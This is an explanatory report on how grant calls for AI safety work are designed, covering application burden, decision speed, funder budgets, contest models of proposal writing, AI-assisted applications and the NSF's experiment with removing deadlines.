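# Application burden, decision speed and deadlines in AI safety grantmaking

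## How a grant call works and what its mechanics can change

AI safety grantmakers give money, most of it from private philanthropists, to people trying to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. The work includes technical research on how AI systems behave and how to control them, research on law and policy, and training for people who want to enter the field. Some applicants are academics whose universities pay their salaries and who want money for students and computing. Others are independent researchers who have no employer and would use the grant as their salary. Founders of new organisations also apply, sometimes before the organisation has a bank account.

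Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder, mainly spends the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It was called Open Philanthropy when it ran its calls of 2024 and early 2025. The figures below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by Manifund, an online platform for public grant proposals. They cover only AI safety work, and a dash means that Manifund gives no figure.

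| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff (full-time equivalent) | General applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1B | 75 | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250M | 3 | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | – | $200M | 18 | No |
| Macroscopic | $30M | – | $100M | 11 | No |
| Astralis Foundation | – | – | $100M | 12 | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 88 | $64M | 10 | Yes |
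| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | $45M | 2 | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | ~$15M | – | $40M | 1 | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $20M | 2 | No |
| BlueDot Impact | ~$0 | ~0 | $11M | 1 | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | – | ~$10M | 2 | Yes |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 | $8M | 2 | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | 20 | $4M | 1 | Yes |

Many of these numbers are Manifund's best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. Taken at face value, the 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, of which the six funders that take general applications account for about $142 million, or 8%. That understates the reach of public calls, since Coefficient Giving also runs calls on particular subjects. Still, most of the money goes to people whom a funder's staff sought out. In active grantmaking, the most deliberate version of this, staff find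 a gap, design a project to fill it and recruit someone to run it. The design of a call therefore affects a minority of the money, and probably matters most to people whom no grantmaker has met yet.

About 140 people, some of them in operations, are to distribute the whole sum (see the staff column). Time to read applications is therefore scarce, and much of what follows is about how funders ration it.

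### From the call to the payment

A request for proposals (RFP) is a funder's public invitation to apply, usually with a stated subject and conditions. The funder can name the topics or gaps it wants people to work on (a targeted call) or accept any idea within a broad mission (an open call). Its other choices concern the mechanics of the call.

Application burden is the time and effort an applicant spends on a grant request, including revisions, budgets and follow-up questions, so a short form can still lead to a long process. According to *Grants*, an overview by BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, applicants need about 15 minutes to ask for up to $20,000 and about 45 minutes to ask for up to $200,000 towards a career change. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which a German investor launched in September 2026, asks for one to three pages and a CV. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*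 estimates that a typical investigation takes around 20 hours of the potential grantee's time over one to three months. Those hours cover the case for the work, the likely difficulties and what the applicant would do with grants of different sizes.

A funder can also split the application into stages. It first asks for an expression of interest (EOI), a short application it uses to decide who may write a full proposal. The Esmée Fairbairn Foundation, a British funder outside AI, publishes its 2025 results for each stage. Of the eligible EOIs, 11% led to an assessment call. The foundation invited 52% of those applicants to write a full proposal, and 91% of the proposals won a grant. The funding rate, the share of applications that receive a grant, is therefore about 5% for eligible EOIs and 91% for full proposals, so few applicants write a long document without being funded. However, most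 successful applications take six to eight months from start to finish.

In a grant round, applications close on a fixed day and the funder judges them together. With rolling applications, people may apply at any time, and decisions may come one by one or in periodic batches. Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several funders share evaluators, works in batches, and an application that misses one round rolls into the next. A round lets evaluators compare proposals side by side, while a funder that answers each application as it arrives has to guess how it compares with later ones.

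The funder then decides how many people read the application. A regrantor, who is given a budget by a donor or fund, can make grants from it without persuading anyone else. At Coefficient Giving, one investigator writes up the case for a grant and senior staff approve it, often within one to two weeks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money mainly for the investor Jaan Tallinn, planned for twelve evaluators in its 2026 main round, with six for the general track and three each for tracks on freedom and fairness. In its S-process, evaluators rank projects and software combines their rankings with the funders' budgets. Because a round lasts months, SFF also offers speculation grants, which are quick grants that one authorised person makes before a round and that are assessed during it.

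Turnaround time is the time from submitting an application to receiving a decision. Most funders publish a figure, but some figures are more reliable than others. BlueDot's is an average of past decisions. The Transformative AI Fund, successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, states a target of six to eight weeks. In November 2026, however, Manifund found a warning on the fund's application form that replies were taking longer than usual.

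After Coefficient Giving conditionally approves a grant, applicants still have to wait for the legal work before they are paid. By then they can be fairly sure of the money, since more than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants are paid. In 2024 the median wait from approval to payment was 22 days for individuals and for US nonprofits, 40 for nonprofits abroad, 50 for US universities and 76 for universities abroad. Adding these medians to Coefficient Giving's typical times for investigation and approval gives a rough total of two to four months for an individual, and four to six for a researcher at a university outside the United States.

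Some of the delay depends on paperwork the applicant can prepare. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* explains that an organisation must legally exist and hold a bank account in its own name before it can receive money. The grant does not cover spending from before its effective date, which by default is the day of the last signature.

### Topic and mechanics are separate choices

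Grant calls differ in how narrowly they define their topics, how long the application form is, and how long applicants wait for a decision, which can be half a year. AI safety funders have tried many combinations of the three.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical safety call was targeted but required little from applicants at first. Its *Request for Proposals* listed 21 research areas, starred the ones staff favoured and warned of a high bar for a few others. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and staff expected to reply within two weeks. Those who passed wrote a full proposal and could hope for a decision about two months after submitting it.

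BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* is an example of an open and light call. BlueDot welcomes "wildcards", and people can ask for money to explore an idea as well as to continue a project. Decisions take five days on average. The call's openness has limits, since people who have taken or taught BlueDot's courses are more likely to get a grant.

Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, ran a targeted call with a heavier timetable in 2026. A research agenda defined the scope, proposals for up to $5 million were due on 17 May, and applicants were to hear in "Summer 2026". By 1 November Manifund could find no announced awardees, but applicants may already have heard privately. Lightcone Commons had also published no results from its first round by then, though one applicant, Manifold Markets, already knew it would get $275,000.

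SFF's 2026 main round was open to projects across a very broad mission. Applications closed on 22 April, and SFF says the whole process takes six to eight months. Before applying, an independent researcher also had to have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives the money on the researcher's behalf. Arranging this adds to the application burden without making the form longer.

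### When a person applies

A simple rule ties these choices to behaviour. A person applies when

*p* × *V* > *C* + *W*

where *p* is the chance of success as the applicant sees it, *V* is what the grant is worth to them over their next-best option, *C* is the cost of writing and *W* is the cost of waiting until the money arrives.

This example uses invented numbers for two applicants. A salaried professor values a grant at $40,000, since the university pays her either way and the grant only adds to what she can do. Her time is scarce, so she values an hour at $100, but a month's wait costs her only $200. An independent researcher values a grant at $50,000 and an hour at $30. Waiting costs him nothing until his savings run out after two months, and $4,000 a month from then on. Both put their chance of success at 20%.

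If the form takes 100 hours and the money arrives a month after they submit it, the professor's expected gain is $8,000 and her cost is $10,200, so she doesn't apply. The researcher expects to gain $10,000 and his time costs $3,000, so he applies. With a five-hour form and a six-month wait, her cost falls to $1,700 and she applies, while his rises to $16,150 and he doesn't. Nearly all of his cost comes from the four months after his savings run out.

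The same arithmetic gives the lowest chance of success at which each of them would bother:

| Design of the call | Professor | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Long form, money in one month | 25.5% | 6% |
| Short form, money in six months | 4.3% | 32.3% |
| Long form, money in six months | 28% | 38% |
| Short form, money in one month | 1.8% | 0.3% |

The researcher can apply and take a job in the meantime, in which case he loses little by waiting. But the grant is worth less to him if he has to resign to accept it, so the delay reduces *V* instead of adding to *W* and still counts against applying.

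The last row of the table shows why funders don't make every application short and every decision fast. If they did, a person with one chance in 300 should apply, and somebody would have to read what they send. Economists have studied this trade-off at academic journals, where authors pay submission fees and wait for referees. Cotton (2013), in *Submission Fees and Response Times in Academic Publishing*, argues that fees and delays both discourage submissions with little hope of acceptance. When some authors can bear fees more easily and others delays, a journal does best with moderate amounts of each. In the model of *An Application Game with Fees and Time Costs*, a journal that relies on delay instead of a higher fee helps tenured authors, who are in much the same position as the professor above. This hurts untenured authors and lowers the journal's quality.

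These are models, and they assume applicants know roughly how good their chances are, which seems doubtful for newcomers. The *p* in the rule is the applicant's own estimate, so a strong applicant from outside the field may set it too low and be put off by a form that an overconfident one would fill in. The chance of success also depends on how many people apply. If a shorter form doubles the number of applicants while the budget stays the same, the average chance halves.

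### Three outcomes to watch

A change in mechanics can alter who applies, what they propose and how well the funder can choose.

Who applies is the hardest of these to observe, because people who decide against applying leave no record. A funder can count its applicants and look at their career stage, employer or country. To learn who was missing, it needs a comparison, ideally between the same call before and after a change.

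The design of a grant call can change what people propose, even if the applicants stay the same. A form that requires milestones and a detailed budget suits work that is already partly planned, while a small, quick grant suits a small test of an idea. Writing proposals with language models may also affect the ideas in them. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports on an analysis of 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 published awards from two US federal science agencies between 2021 and 2025. The analysis linked language model use to more generic ideas, often close to earlier projects. The data are observational, so part of the link may come from who chose to use the models.

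How well a funder can choose depends on how much each application reveals and how many applications each reader has to assess. Long forms used to keep numbers down by deterring some applicants, but AI has made them easy to fill in. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* summarises figures that Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon gathered from 12 research funders in six countries. Applications rose by 57% between 2022 and 2025, with increases ranging from 14% for one British fellowship to 142% for a European one. Rees and Wilsdon think AI accounts for a significant part of the rise, but acknowledge that some of the changes have other explanations. Coefficient Giving's call for founders of new AI safety organisations, which opened in September 2026 with no deadline, already filters out submissions that appear to be AI-generated, and does so automatically.

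## The long academic proposal and what it costs

Academic scientists raise much of their money by writing long proposals to public funders, which in the United States include the National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and NASA. Applicants to these agencies have reported in surveys how much time they spend on proposals, and an Australian funder halved its form between two such surveys. The time a long application takes is therefore easier to estimate in academic science than in AI safety.

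### Hours per proposal and hours per grant

*To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) surveyed 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists in the United States in late 2012 about their latest proposal to one of the three agencies. On average, the principal investigator, who leads the project, spent 116 hours on the proposal, and the co-investigators spent 55 hours between them. Those 171 hours include background reading, data analysis, the budget and letters of support. That is more than eight times the 20 hours that Coefficient Giving estimates for its own applicants.

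People who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to win. Effort could still help, but experienced applicants may need fewer hours and anxious ones may put in more, which could hide its effect.

If each proposal takes 171 hours and one in five wins, applicants spend 855 hours for every grant awarded. That is about 21 weeks of full-time work, including 684 hours on proposals that fail. Writing proposals can also have benefits apart from the money, which psychologists rated at 5.2 on average and astronomers at 4.7 on a seven-point scale. They agreed more strongly that writing helped their scientific thinking than that it brought them new collaborators.

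Von Hippel and von Hippel also warn that funding rates below about 20% will drive at least half of active researchers away from federal grants. They calculated this figure, rather than observing it, by assuming that researchers stop applying after three years without an award. Someone who submits one proposal a year, each with an independent 20% chance, has a 0.8³ = 51% chance of winning nothing in that time. Submitting two a year would cut the risk to 26% but double the work.

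However, the chances are not really independent. Fifty respondents had applied both in 2009–2011 and in 2012 and knew their latest result. Of the 35 with a recent grant, 17 won again, compared with one of the 15 without. If recent winners take half the money, everyone else competes at a funding rate of about 12%, and 68% of them will still have no grant after three attempts. The paper puts the share of all proposers who would lose out at 78%, although multiplying its figures gives 57%. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the overall funding rate overstates a newcomer's chances.

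NIH funding rates have since fallen to the 20% mark. According to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, a notice from an association of nurse leaders, the rate fell in a year from 26% to 19% for researchers within ten years of their degree and from 27% to 20% for established researchers. More people applied, and NIH had to start paying multi-year grants up front, which left less money for new ones.

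### How writing can use up the value of a grant

Every applicant in a grant competition spends time on a proposal, but only the winners receive funding. Gross and Bergstrom (2018), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, use the economic theory of contests to examine how much of the funding's value is lost to the effort of applying.

Each researcher in their model has an idea of value *v*, which she knows and the funder doesn't. She chooses how strong a proposal to write, *x*. A stronger proposal takes more time, which she could have spent on research, but a good idea is easier to write up well than a poor one. In their numerical example the cost is *x*²/*v*. She recovers a share *k* of it, which they set at a third, because writing sharpens her ideas. The funder ranks the proposals and pays for the top fraction *p*. She therefore picks the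 *x* that gives the largest value of

(*v* + *v*₀) × *η*(*x*) − (1 − *k*) × *x*²/*v*

where *η*(*x*) is the chance that a proposal of strength *x* wins and *v*₀ is a private reward for winning, such as a promotion.

Suppose there is no private reward and reviewers rank proposals perfectly. Then only people whose ideas are good enough to win apply, and they all write equally strong proposals. The person just below the cutoff determines how strong those proposals must be. If they were any weaker, she could outdo them with less effort than her idea is worth, so the winners have to make them strong enough that matching them would take as much effort as her idea is worth. When the funder has fewer grants to give, the person just below the cutoff has a better idea and would work harder to win, so every winner has to write a stronger proposal.

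The table works this through for the example in the paper, where ideas are worth between 0.25 and 1 and good ones are rare.

| Share of researchers funded | Average value of a funded project | Research lost to writing, per grant | Net gain per grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

As money gets scarcer, the funder picks better projects, but the effort of writing proposals rises faster than the value of those projects. When a very large number of applicants compete for only one grant, the gain disappears.

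Real reviewers disagree, which reduces this waste because applicants gain little by polishing a proposal that reviewers can't tell from the next one. Private rewards increase it. With *v*₀ at 0.25 and a 15% funding rate, the effort spent on writing amounts to 0.85 per grant, more than the 0.81 that the research is worth. An independent AI safety researcher who would live on the grant has a strong private reason to keep polishing.

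In a partial lottery, reviewers only decide which proposals are good enough, and the funder picks winners from those at random. Say 45% of researchers qualify and there is money for 15%. Qualifying then gives a one-in-three chance of a grant, so it is worth a third as much as a grant, and researchers put in a third as much effort to qualify. Three people qualify for each grant, so the total effort per grant is 0.38, the same as in a competition that funds 45%. The net gain is 0.28, compared with 0.18 for an ordinary competition that funds 15%. If there is money for only 5%, the lottery still yields 0.28, while the competition yields 0.11.

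A lottery therefore does better when good ideas outnumber grants and reviewers can screen out the bad ones with little effort. The example doesn't justify dropping proposals altogether. A draw among everybody, with no proposals, would score 0.50, higher than any row of the table, but the example assumes that even the worst idea has some value and that the pool of ideas stays the same whatever the funder does. A funder that stopped reading proposals couldn't count on either assumption.

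Gross and Bergstrom chose their numbers for illustration, and they knew of no study that had compared the efficiency of lotteries and competitions in practice. They also suggest letting programme officers scout for promising people, much as AI safety funders do in active grantmaking, but warn that scouts may keep returning to people who are already successful.

### Whether writing a proposal is research

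How bad this is depends on how much of the writing is wasted. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2024) looks for signs of waste in a survey of professors at about 150 US universities. It analyzes the 2,640 who expected to spend time raising money. On average, they planned to spend 7 hours a week on fundraising over the next five years, alongside 20 hours on research and 24 on teaching, administration and other duties. They expected to raise about $130,000 a year.

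Myers found no significant link between how much proposal writing and how much research professors planned, after adjusting for expected funding and many personal and professional traits. This suggests that writing proposals doesn't simply displace research. By contrast, 10% more time on other duties was associated with nearly 3% less research. One explanation is that working on a proposal improves the idea and gives the researcher more reason to pursue it. Myers also cites an earlier survey in which scientists said 38% of their proposal time contributed directly to their scholarship.

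Myers adds a benefit to the contest model that the applicant doesn't take into account, the value to society of the thinking that goes into proposals, including those that lose. If this benefit is large enough, it reverses Gross and Bergstrom's result, and fiercer competition produces more value per grant. If it is small, their result still holds.

The survey doesn't establish which case is real. Only 3.3% of the professors invited completed it, and the hours are forecasts that nobody checked. In a simpler version of the analysis, an extra hour of fundraising was associated with five to seven minutes less research, compared with about 20 minutes less for an extra hour of other duties. Professors may also write proposals in the evening, in which case they lose free time instead of research time.

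Myers recommends that application forms ask for work that is valuable even if the grant is refused, such as a clear research question and a plan for answering it. Requiring results that cost money to produce would exclude people who have not yet had funding.

### Who applies when applying is costly

Long forms also act as a filter. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) surveys the economic theory of this filtering, which starts from much the same decision rule as the one given earlier.

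How well the filter works depends on the quality of review. When reviewers read carelessly or disagree a lot, the chance of winning depends less on merit. Weak applicants then become more hopeful and more of them apply, which lowers the average quality of the pool. A funder that shortens its form and also spends less time on each application therefore weakens the filter in two ways.

More money can also lower the share of applications that get funded. After the 2009 US stimulus increased research budgets, applications grew by more than the money did, and a smaller fraction succeeded. The same could happen to AI safety funders whose budgets are growing quickly.

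A funder learns nothing from some paperwork except that the applicant was willing to do it. In one model that Carnehl and colleagues describe, such paperwork can be worth requiring if a few applicants value the grant far more than the rest, because they are the ones who will complete it. Otherwise, the funder does better to drop the paperwork and choose by lottery. But an applicant may value a grant highly because the project is excellent or because they need the income, and the paperwork can't distinguish between these reasons.

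Another model in the survey counts against lotteries. It assumes that applicants can improve the project itself. Under certain conditions, a fixed bar then gives them the strongest incentive to do so, while a random draw weakens that incentive. So the choice between a lottery and a competition depends largely on whether effort improves the research or only its presentation, which is the question Myers raised.

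### What happened when forms got shorter

In 2014 Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council cut its main project application from about 100 pages to 50, and the fields in its online form from 180 to 68. Barnett, Graves and colleagues surveyed 446 applicants in 2012 and another 236 after the change (*The impact of a streamlined funding application process on application time*, 2015).

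Time spent on applications did not fall. The average application took the whole team 34 working days (about 255 hours) before the change and 38 (about 285 hours) after it. Assuming 3,727 applications in both cases, the total is 547 working years before and 614 after. Only lead researchers resubmitting an earlier proposal spent less time on average, 18 days instead of 21, and that difference could be due to chance.

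Barnett and colleagues suggest that researchers may decide how much time to spend on an application based on what they stand to win. An average grant was worth A$650,000, so at a 20% funding rate an application had an expected value of A$130,000, which makes a month or two of work reasonable. Competition was also getting tougher, as the funding rate fell from 23.5% in 2010 to 16.9% in 2013. This fits the contest model, in which the prize and the number of rivals determine the effort and the format hardly matters. But there are also more mundane explanations. The council didn't change the scientific plan and track record, which take up most of the time, and applicants had to rework old material to fit the new format.

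Three-quarters of respondents still preferred the shorter form, and the time researchers spent logged in to the submission system fell by half. Some said they had put more work into the science because there was less else to do. The samples were not random and people estimated their own hours, so a difference of four days may not be reliable, but a large saving would probably have shown up.

A smaller Australian scheme for health services research went further and limited proposals to 1,200 words. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* says applicants reported spending an average of seven days on their proposals. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* reports that the scheme made 21 grants worth A$1.2 million in total over four rounds, and that winners heard within eight weeks. Seven days is about a fifth of the time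 the council's applicants spent, but the average grant, at A$57,000, was also only about an eleventh the size of the council's. The smaller grants may have reduced the time applicants spent as much as the word limit did.

Splitting an application into two stages has a mixed record. NSF tried it in two biology divisions from 2012, partly to reduce the workload. Gross and Bergstrom report that the total workload barely changed and that NSF later dropped the arrangement. British health researchers interviewed for *An in-depth exploration of researcher experiences of time and effort* described a similar problem. They had to work out many details and get approvals before the first stage, so two stages moved the work earlier without reducing it. If a funder wants applicants to spend only an hour on a 300-word expression of interest, it has to make sure that spending three weeks on it doesn't improve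 their chances.

### What length screens for once AI can write

Long proposals were informative partly because they were hard to write. In the contest model, a researcher with a weak idea doesn't apply because making it look strong would take too much of her time. But Geraint Rees of University College London argues in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* that the marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero when an AI agent can write and submit it.

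Applications have risen. Rees and Wilsdon found a 57% increase among 12 funders, most of it in a single year, since the Research on Research Institute puts growth from 2022 to 2024 at only 17%. The European Research Council (ERC) received 7,710 applications for its latest Starting Grants, which go to early-career scientists. In the previous round, the ERC received 4,807 applications and funded 8.8% of them, according to UKRO's *The ERC announces the winners of its 2026 Starting Grant competition* (2026).

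AI is only part of the explanation. Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) notes that the ERC had just opened the scheme to people up to ten years past their doctorate, when the window had been two to seven years. It also had money for 373 grants, down from 421. The expected funding rate is 4.8%. It would have been 5.5% with the old number of grants and 7.8% with the old number of applications, so the extra applications account for most of the fall. If each proposal still took 171 hours, applicants would now spend about 3,560 hours for every grant awarded. Nobody has measured how far AI has reduced the time per proposal.

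The wider window for early-career scientists doesn't affect the ERC's Advanced Grants, which are for established researchers, so they are a useful comparison. Applications rose by 37% in two years, to 3,458, but by only 3.9% in the second year (ERC, 2026). If better AI tools were the main cause, growth should have continued as the tools improved.

AI-written text does not seem to put reviewers off. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) analyses NSF and NIH submissions from two large US universities, including unfunded ones. At NIH, proposals with heavy signs of AI use were about four percentage points more likely to be funded than those with light signs, even among proposals by the same investigator. The study found no significant link at NSF.

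A long form can still screen for things that a language model can't supply, such as pilot data, a working partnership or a laboratory. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, point out that this favours ready projects over important questions. They compare a study of a widely used English-language news system, which already has data and measures, with a study of a language few people speak, where the first year might go into making research possible. A panel can reasonably judge the first more feasible, but the second language then stays unstudied because no earlier research has laid the groundwork. Newer topics in AI safety could face the same problem.

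Funders have tried several substitutes for length. NIH (2025) limited each principal investigator to six applications per calendar year, starting with those due on 25 September 2025. It had evidence that AI tools had let investigators submit more than 40 in one round. It also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed, but this rule is much harder to enforce than the limit on applications.

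The limit of six is generous. The astronomers and psychologists in the 2012 survey submitted about one proposal a year, and NIH expected the limit to affect few people. It stops one person from flooding the system, but not many more people from applying once each. It also gives applicants a reason to hold back weak ideas, even when AI makes proposals easier to write, because each application uses a slot that could have gone to a better idea. The ERC gets a similar effect by making some applicants who fail at an early stage wait two years before reapplying. A lottery would need a similar rule, since otherwise applicants could improve their odds by submitting more proposals.

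Letting AI do the first round of rejections has gone badly so far. In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half the applications to a British cybersecurity call before anyone read them. Ten days later, after protests, the organisers promised to reassess all the rejected applications, according to the magazine's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

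The protesters could point to weak evidence for such tools, though human reviewers agree only weakly with each other too. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) had six open-weight models score 2,267 British applications. The best model's scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, compared with 0.24 between reviewers. Its correlation with members of the final panels was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between panellists. Yusuf thinks such scores might help to pick out the weakest proposals. The best of the six was Gemma 3 27B, a small model from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

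Rees and Wilsdon would prefer funders to look less at the text and more at the applicant's team and past research, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*. A track record is hard to fake, but newcomers don't have one, and they already do badly under the current system. The Research on Research Institute acknowledges the risk to early-career researchers and emerging fields, and much of AI safety falls into one or both of these groups.

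UKRI (2026), the UK's main public research funder, is keeping people in charge of decisions while it tests other methods. From October 2026, its measures include working with universities to limit the number of applications to some calls, having its own staff reject weak applications early, and interviewing applicants for higher-risk awards. An interview can show whether an applicant understands the plan, even if someone else wrote it, but it takes staff time, which AI safety funders are short of.

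## The US National Science Foundation's removal of deadlines

In 2015, four of NSF's earth science programmes stopped setting deadlines, and the number of proposals fell by more than half. This was a simpler way to reduce NSF's workload than shortening forms or splitting them into stages.

### The pilot and its spread

The programmes covered hydrology, sedimentary geology and palaeobiology, geobiology and low-temperature geochemistry, and the study of landforms and land use. Each had two deadlines a year. Roger Wakimoto, NSF's head of geosciences, wrote in a letter to researchers, *Removal of deadlines for program solicitations within the Surface Earth Processes Section*, that a rise in submissions had increased the work of reviewers, panel members and staff. He hoped that removing the deadlines would spread this work over the year, give researchers more time to prepare and raise the success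 rate.

The last deadlines fell in January 2015. After a three-month pause, researchers could submit at any time from 16 April. Panels and outside reviewers still judged the proposals, and the division kept its rule that researchers could not resubmit a declined proposal until a year after they first submitted it.

The four programmes received 804 proposals in 2014. In the eleven months from April 2015 they received 327, according to a *Science* story quoted in *Experiment shows eliminating deadlines dramatically reduces submissions* (2016). Wakimoto told an advisory committee that proposals had dropped by 59%, but this compares eleven months with twelve. At the same monthly rate, a full year would have brought about 357 proposals, a fall of about 56%.

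The first year may also have been unusually quiet, because anyone with a proposal nearly ready had good reason to submit it by the January deadline. But numbers stayed low afterwards. *Understanding the Use and Potential Effects of a No-Deadlines Approach* (Fox, Chandler and colleagues, 2022), a review that NSF commissioned, estimates that the hydrology programme fell from 240 proposals a year in fiscal years 2013 and 2014 to about 88 in 2016 and 2017.

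NSF had already tried dropping deadlines in 2012, on a programme for instruments and facilities that received about 167 proposals a year. Submissions there also fell steeply. In 2017 the agency extended the pilot to tectonics, geophysics, petrology and geochemistry, and EarthScope, which was about to close. Engineering and biology removed deadlines from their core programmes in 2018, computing did so for small projects in 2020, and materials research followed in 2021.

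Submissions fell wherever NSF compared the years before and after it removed deadlines. Fox and colleagues report declines ranging from 35% to 63%. The 35% decline was in a small cybersecurity category, which went from 31 proposals to 20, and the 63% decline was in hydrology.

It is less certain how much of this was due to removing deadlines. Fox and colleagues found 13 studies of deadlines in grantmaking, of which 12 concerned NSF. Nine of those tried to measure the effect of removing deadlines, and Fox and colleagues rated all nine as weak causal evidence. None tested for statistical significance, and other things were changing too. Biology, for example, dropped preliminary proposals for some programmes at the same time as deadlines. Proposals to NSF as a whole also fell by 17% over a decade, which a University of Houston administrator attributed partly to researchers turning to other agencies.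 But a slow decline of that size can't explain why four programmes lost more than half their proposals in a year.

The one better comparison is in *No-Deadlines Synthetic Control and Exploratory Outcomes Analysis* (Fesler and Fox, 2022), which covers NSF's Arctic and Antarctic programmes. To estimate how many proposals each would have received with deadlines, Fesler and Fox combined data from other geoscience programmes that had kept theirs, weighted to match the polar programme closely in the years before the change. Each polar programme received 123 to 128 fewer proposals than estimated. Fesler and Fox chose these two programmes from twelve because the earlier trends matched well, and they did so before plotting the later years, so they weren't selecting the largest effects. They call the analysis exploratory and don't extend it to other programmes.

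### Why fewer people apply

Without a deadline, putting a proposal off for another day costs very little. The professor in the earlier example loses $200 for every month she waits for money. Missing a half-yearly deadline would make her wait six months longer and cost her $1,200, whereas with no deadline, a day's delay costs her about $7. She faces the same choice again the next day, so she will keep putting lectures and reports that are due on Friday ahead of the proposal.

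Removing deadlines might have a smaller effect on AI safety applicants who need the grant to live on. NSF's applicants mostly have salaries, whereas the independent researcher in that example loses $4,000 a month, or about $130 a day, once his savings run out, so he has much less reason to delay.

Experiments outside grantmaking give this explanation some support. Fox and colleagues describe one in which online workers chose urgent tasks over better-paid ones. In another, Indian farmers given six months to reach a savings target were four times as likely to open a bank account when the deadline fell in December as when it fell in January. But in a survey experiment with 2,133 people, those given a week to respond were slightly less likely to do so than those given no deadline. All of these tasks are far simpler than writing a research proposal.

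Fox and colleagues report that submissions stayed lower for at least nine years. The economist Chris Blattman, commenting on the pilot in 2016, had agreed that procrastination was part of the explanation but suspected that the effect might be temporary. If people were only taking a few extra weeks, submissions would have recovered. Postponement can explain the lasting fall only if people wait longer before every proposal. For a fall of 56%, someone who used to apply once a year would have to apply every 27 months.

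Another possibility is that deadlines produce proposals that nobody would otherwise write. A researcher facing a deadline may put together whatever material is available, or resubmit a proposal that failed in an earlier round. In the four pilot programmes, resubmissions fell after the change, and so did the number of proposals that NSF returned without review for breaking its rules. We would expect both declines if researchers were less rushed, but both numbers would have dropped anyway because fewer proposals came in. Withdrawals, however, rose substantially, perhaps because people found it easier to pull a flawed proposal when they could send a better one the following month.

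Some scientists complained about the change because deadlines had motivated them. Alex Isern, who ran the section with the four programmes, replied that they now had "365 deadlines a year", according to the Geological Society of London. But a deadline motivates people because missing it has consequences, and applicants who can submit on any day lose little by waiting until the next.

University administration may also matter. In Blattman's experience, it is sometimes impossible to get a bureaucracy to do anything without a hard deadline. A research office can put off a proposal with no due date to handle those that have one, and Blattman predicted that the change would reward better administrators. Large teams may have a similar problem, since a shared date helps people coordinate. After the change, engineering and biology received proposals from fewer institutions, which fits this explanation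 but could also reflect the smaller number of proposals. Fox and colleagues did not interview university grants staff, so this explanation remains untested.

Submissions spread out over the year, but small peaks remained around August in geosciences and in mid-December in biology. Some applicants seem to have treated the start of term or the Christmas holidays as a deadline in place of NSF's.

### What happened to applicants, funding rates and quality

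Isern reported in 2016 that the change had not affected applicants' ages or types of university. NSF's later analyses also found no substantial change in the shares of women, early-career researchers or under-represented ethnic groups. Applications therefore seem to have fallen by similar proportions across these groups. The shares don't show whether the same people applied less often, whether some stopped applying, or whether the ideas no longer submitted to NSF went to another funder.

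Funding rates rose by 1 to 17 percentage points, depending on the programme. Much of the rise came from dividing a fixed number of grants among fewer applicants. In molecular and cellular biology the rate roughly doubled, from 16% in 2018 to 33% in 2020. If each proposal takes 171 hours, as in the 2012 survey of astronomers and psychologists, the time applicants to that division spent per grant awarded fell from about 1,070 hours to about 520, whereas halving the length of the Australian form had saved no time.

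The University of Houston article, citing *Science*, reports that the success rate for biology as a whole doubled from 18% in 2011 to 36% in 2020 as demand halved. The NSF removed the deadlines only partway through that period.

The change reduced reviewers' workload. The average biology panel handled 60 projects in 2016 and 24 in 2021, partly because meetings moved online. Turnaround times also fell, by 2% in the instruments programme and by 24% in cybersecurity. A funder can also try to save staff time by doing the opposite, as the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety work, did when it moved from rolling applications to rounds.

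Whether the proposals got better is harder to say, because each part of NSF used its own measure and the results differ.

| Part of NSF | Reviewers' rating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | "Exceptional" | 13% (2015–18) | 15% (2019) |
| Engineering | "Underperformed" | 35% (2015–18) | 30% (2019) |
| Biology | "Very good to excellent" | about 29% (2018) | about 22% (2020) |
| Cybersecurity | "Fair/poor" or "poor" | 6% (2018) | 14% (2020) |

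In cybersecurity, the average score rose by 2%, but the share of very weak proposals more than doubled. In the polar programmes, Fesler and Fox found that the share of proposals rated fair fell by 4 to 9 percentage points relative to the stand-ins, while the share of top-rated proposals showed no consistent change.

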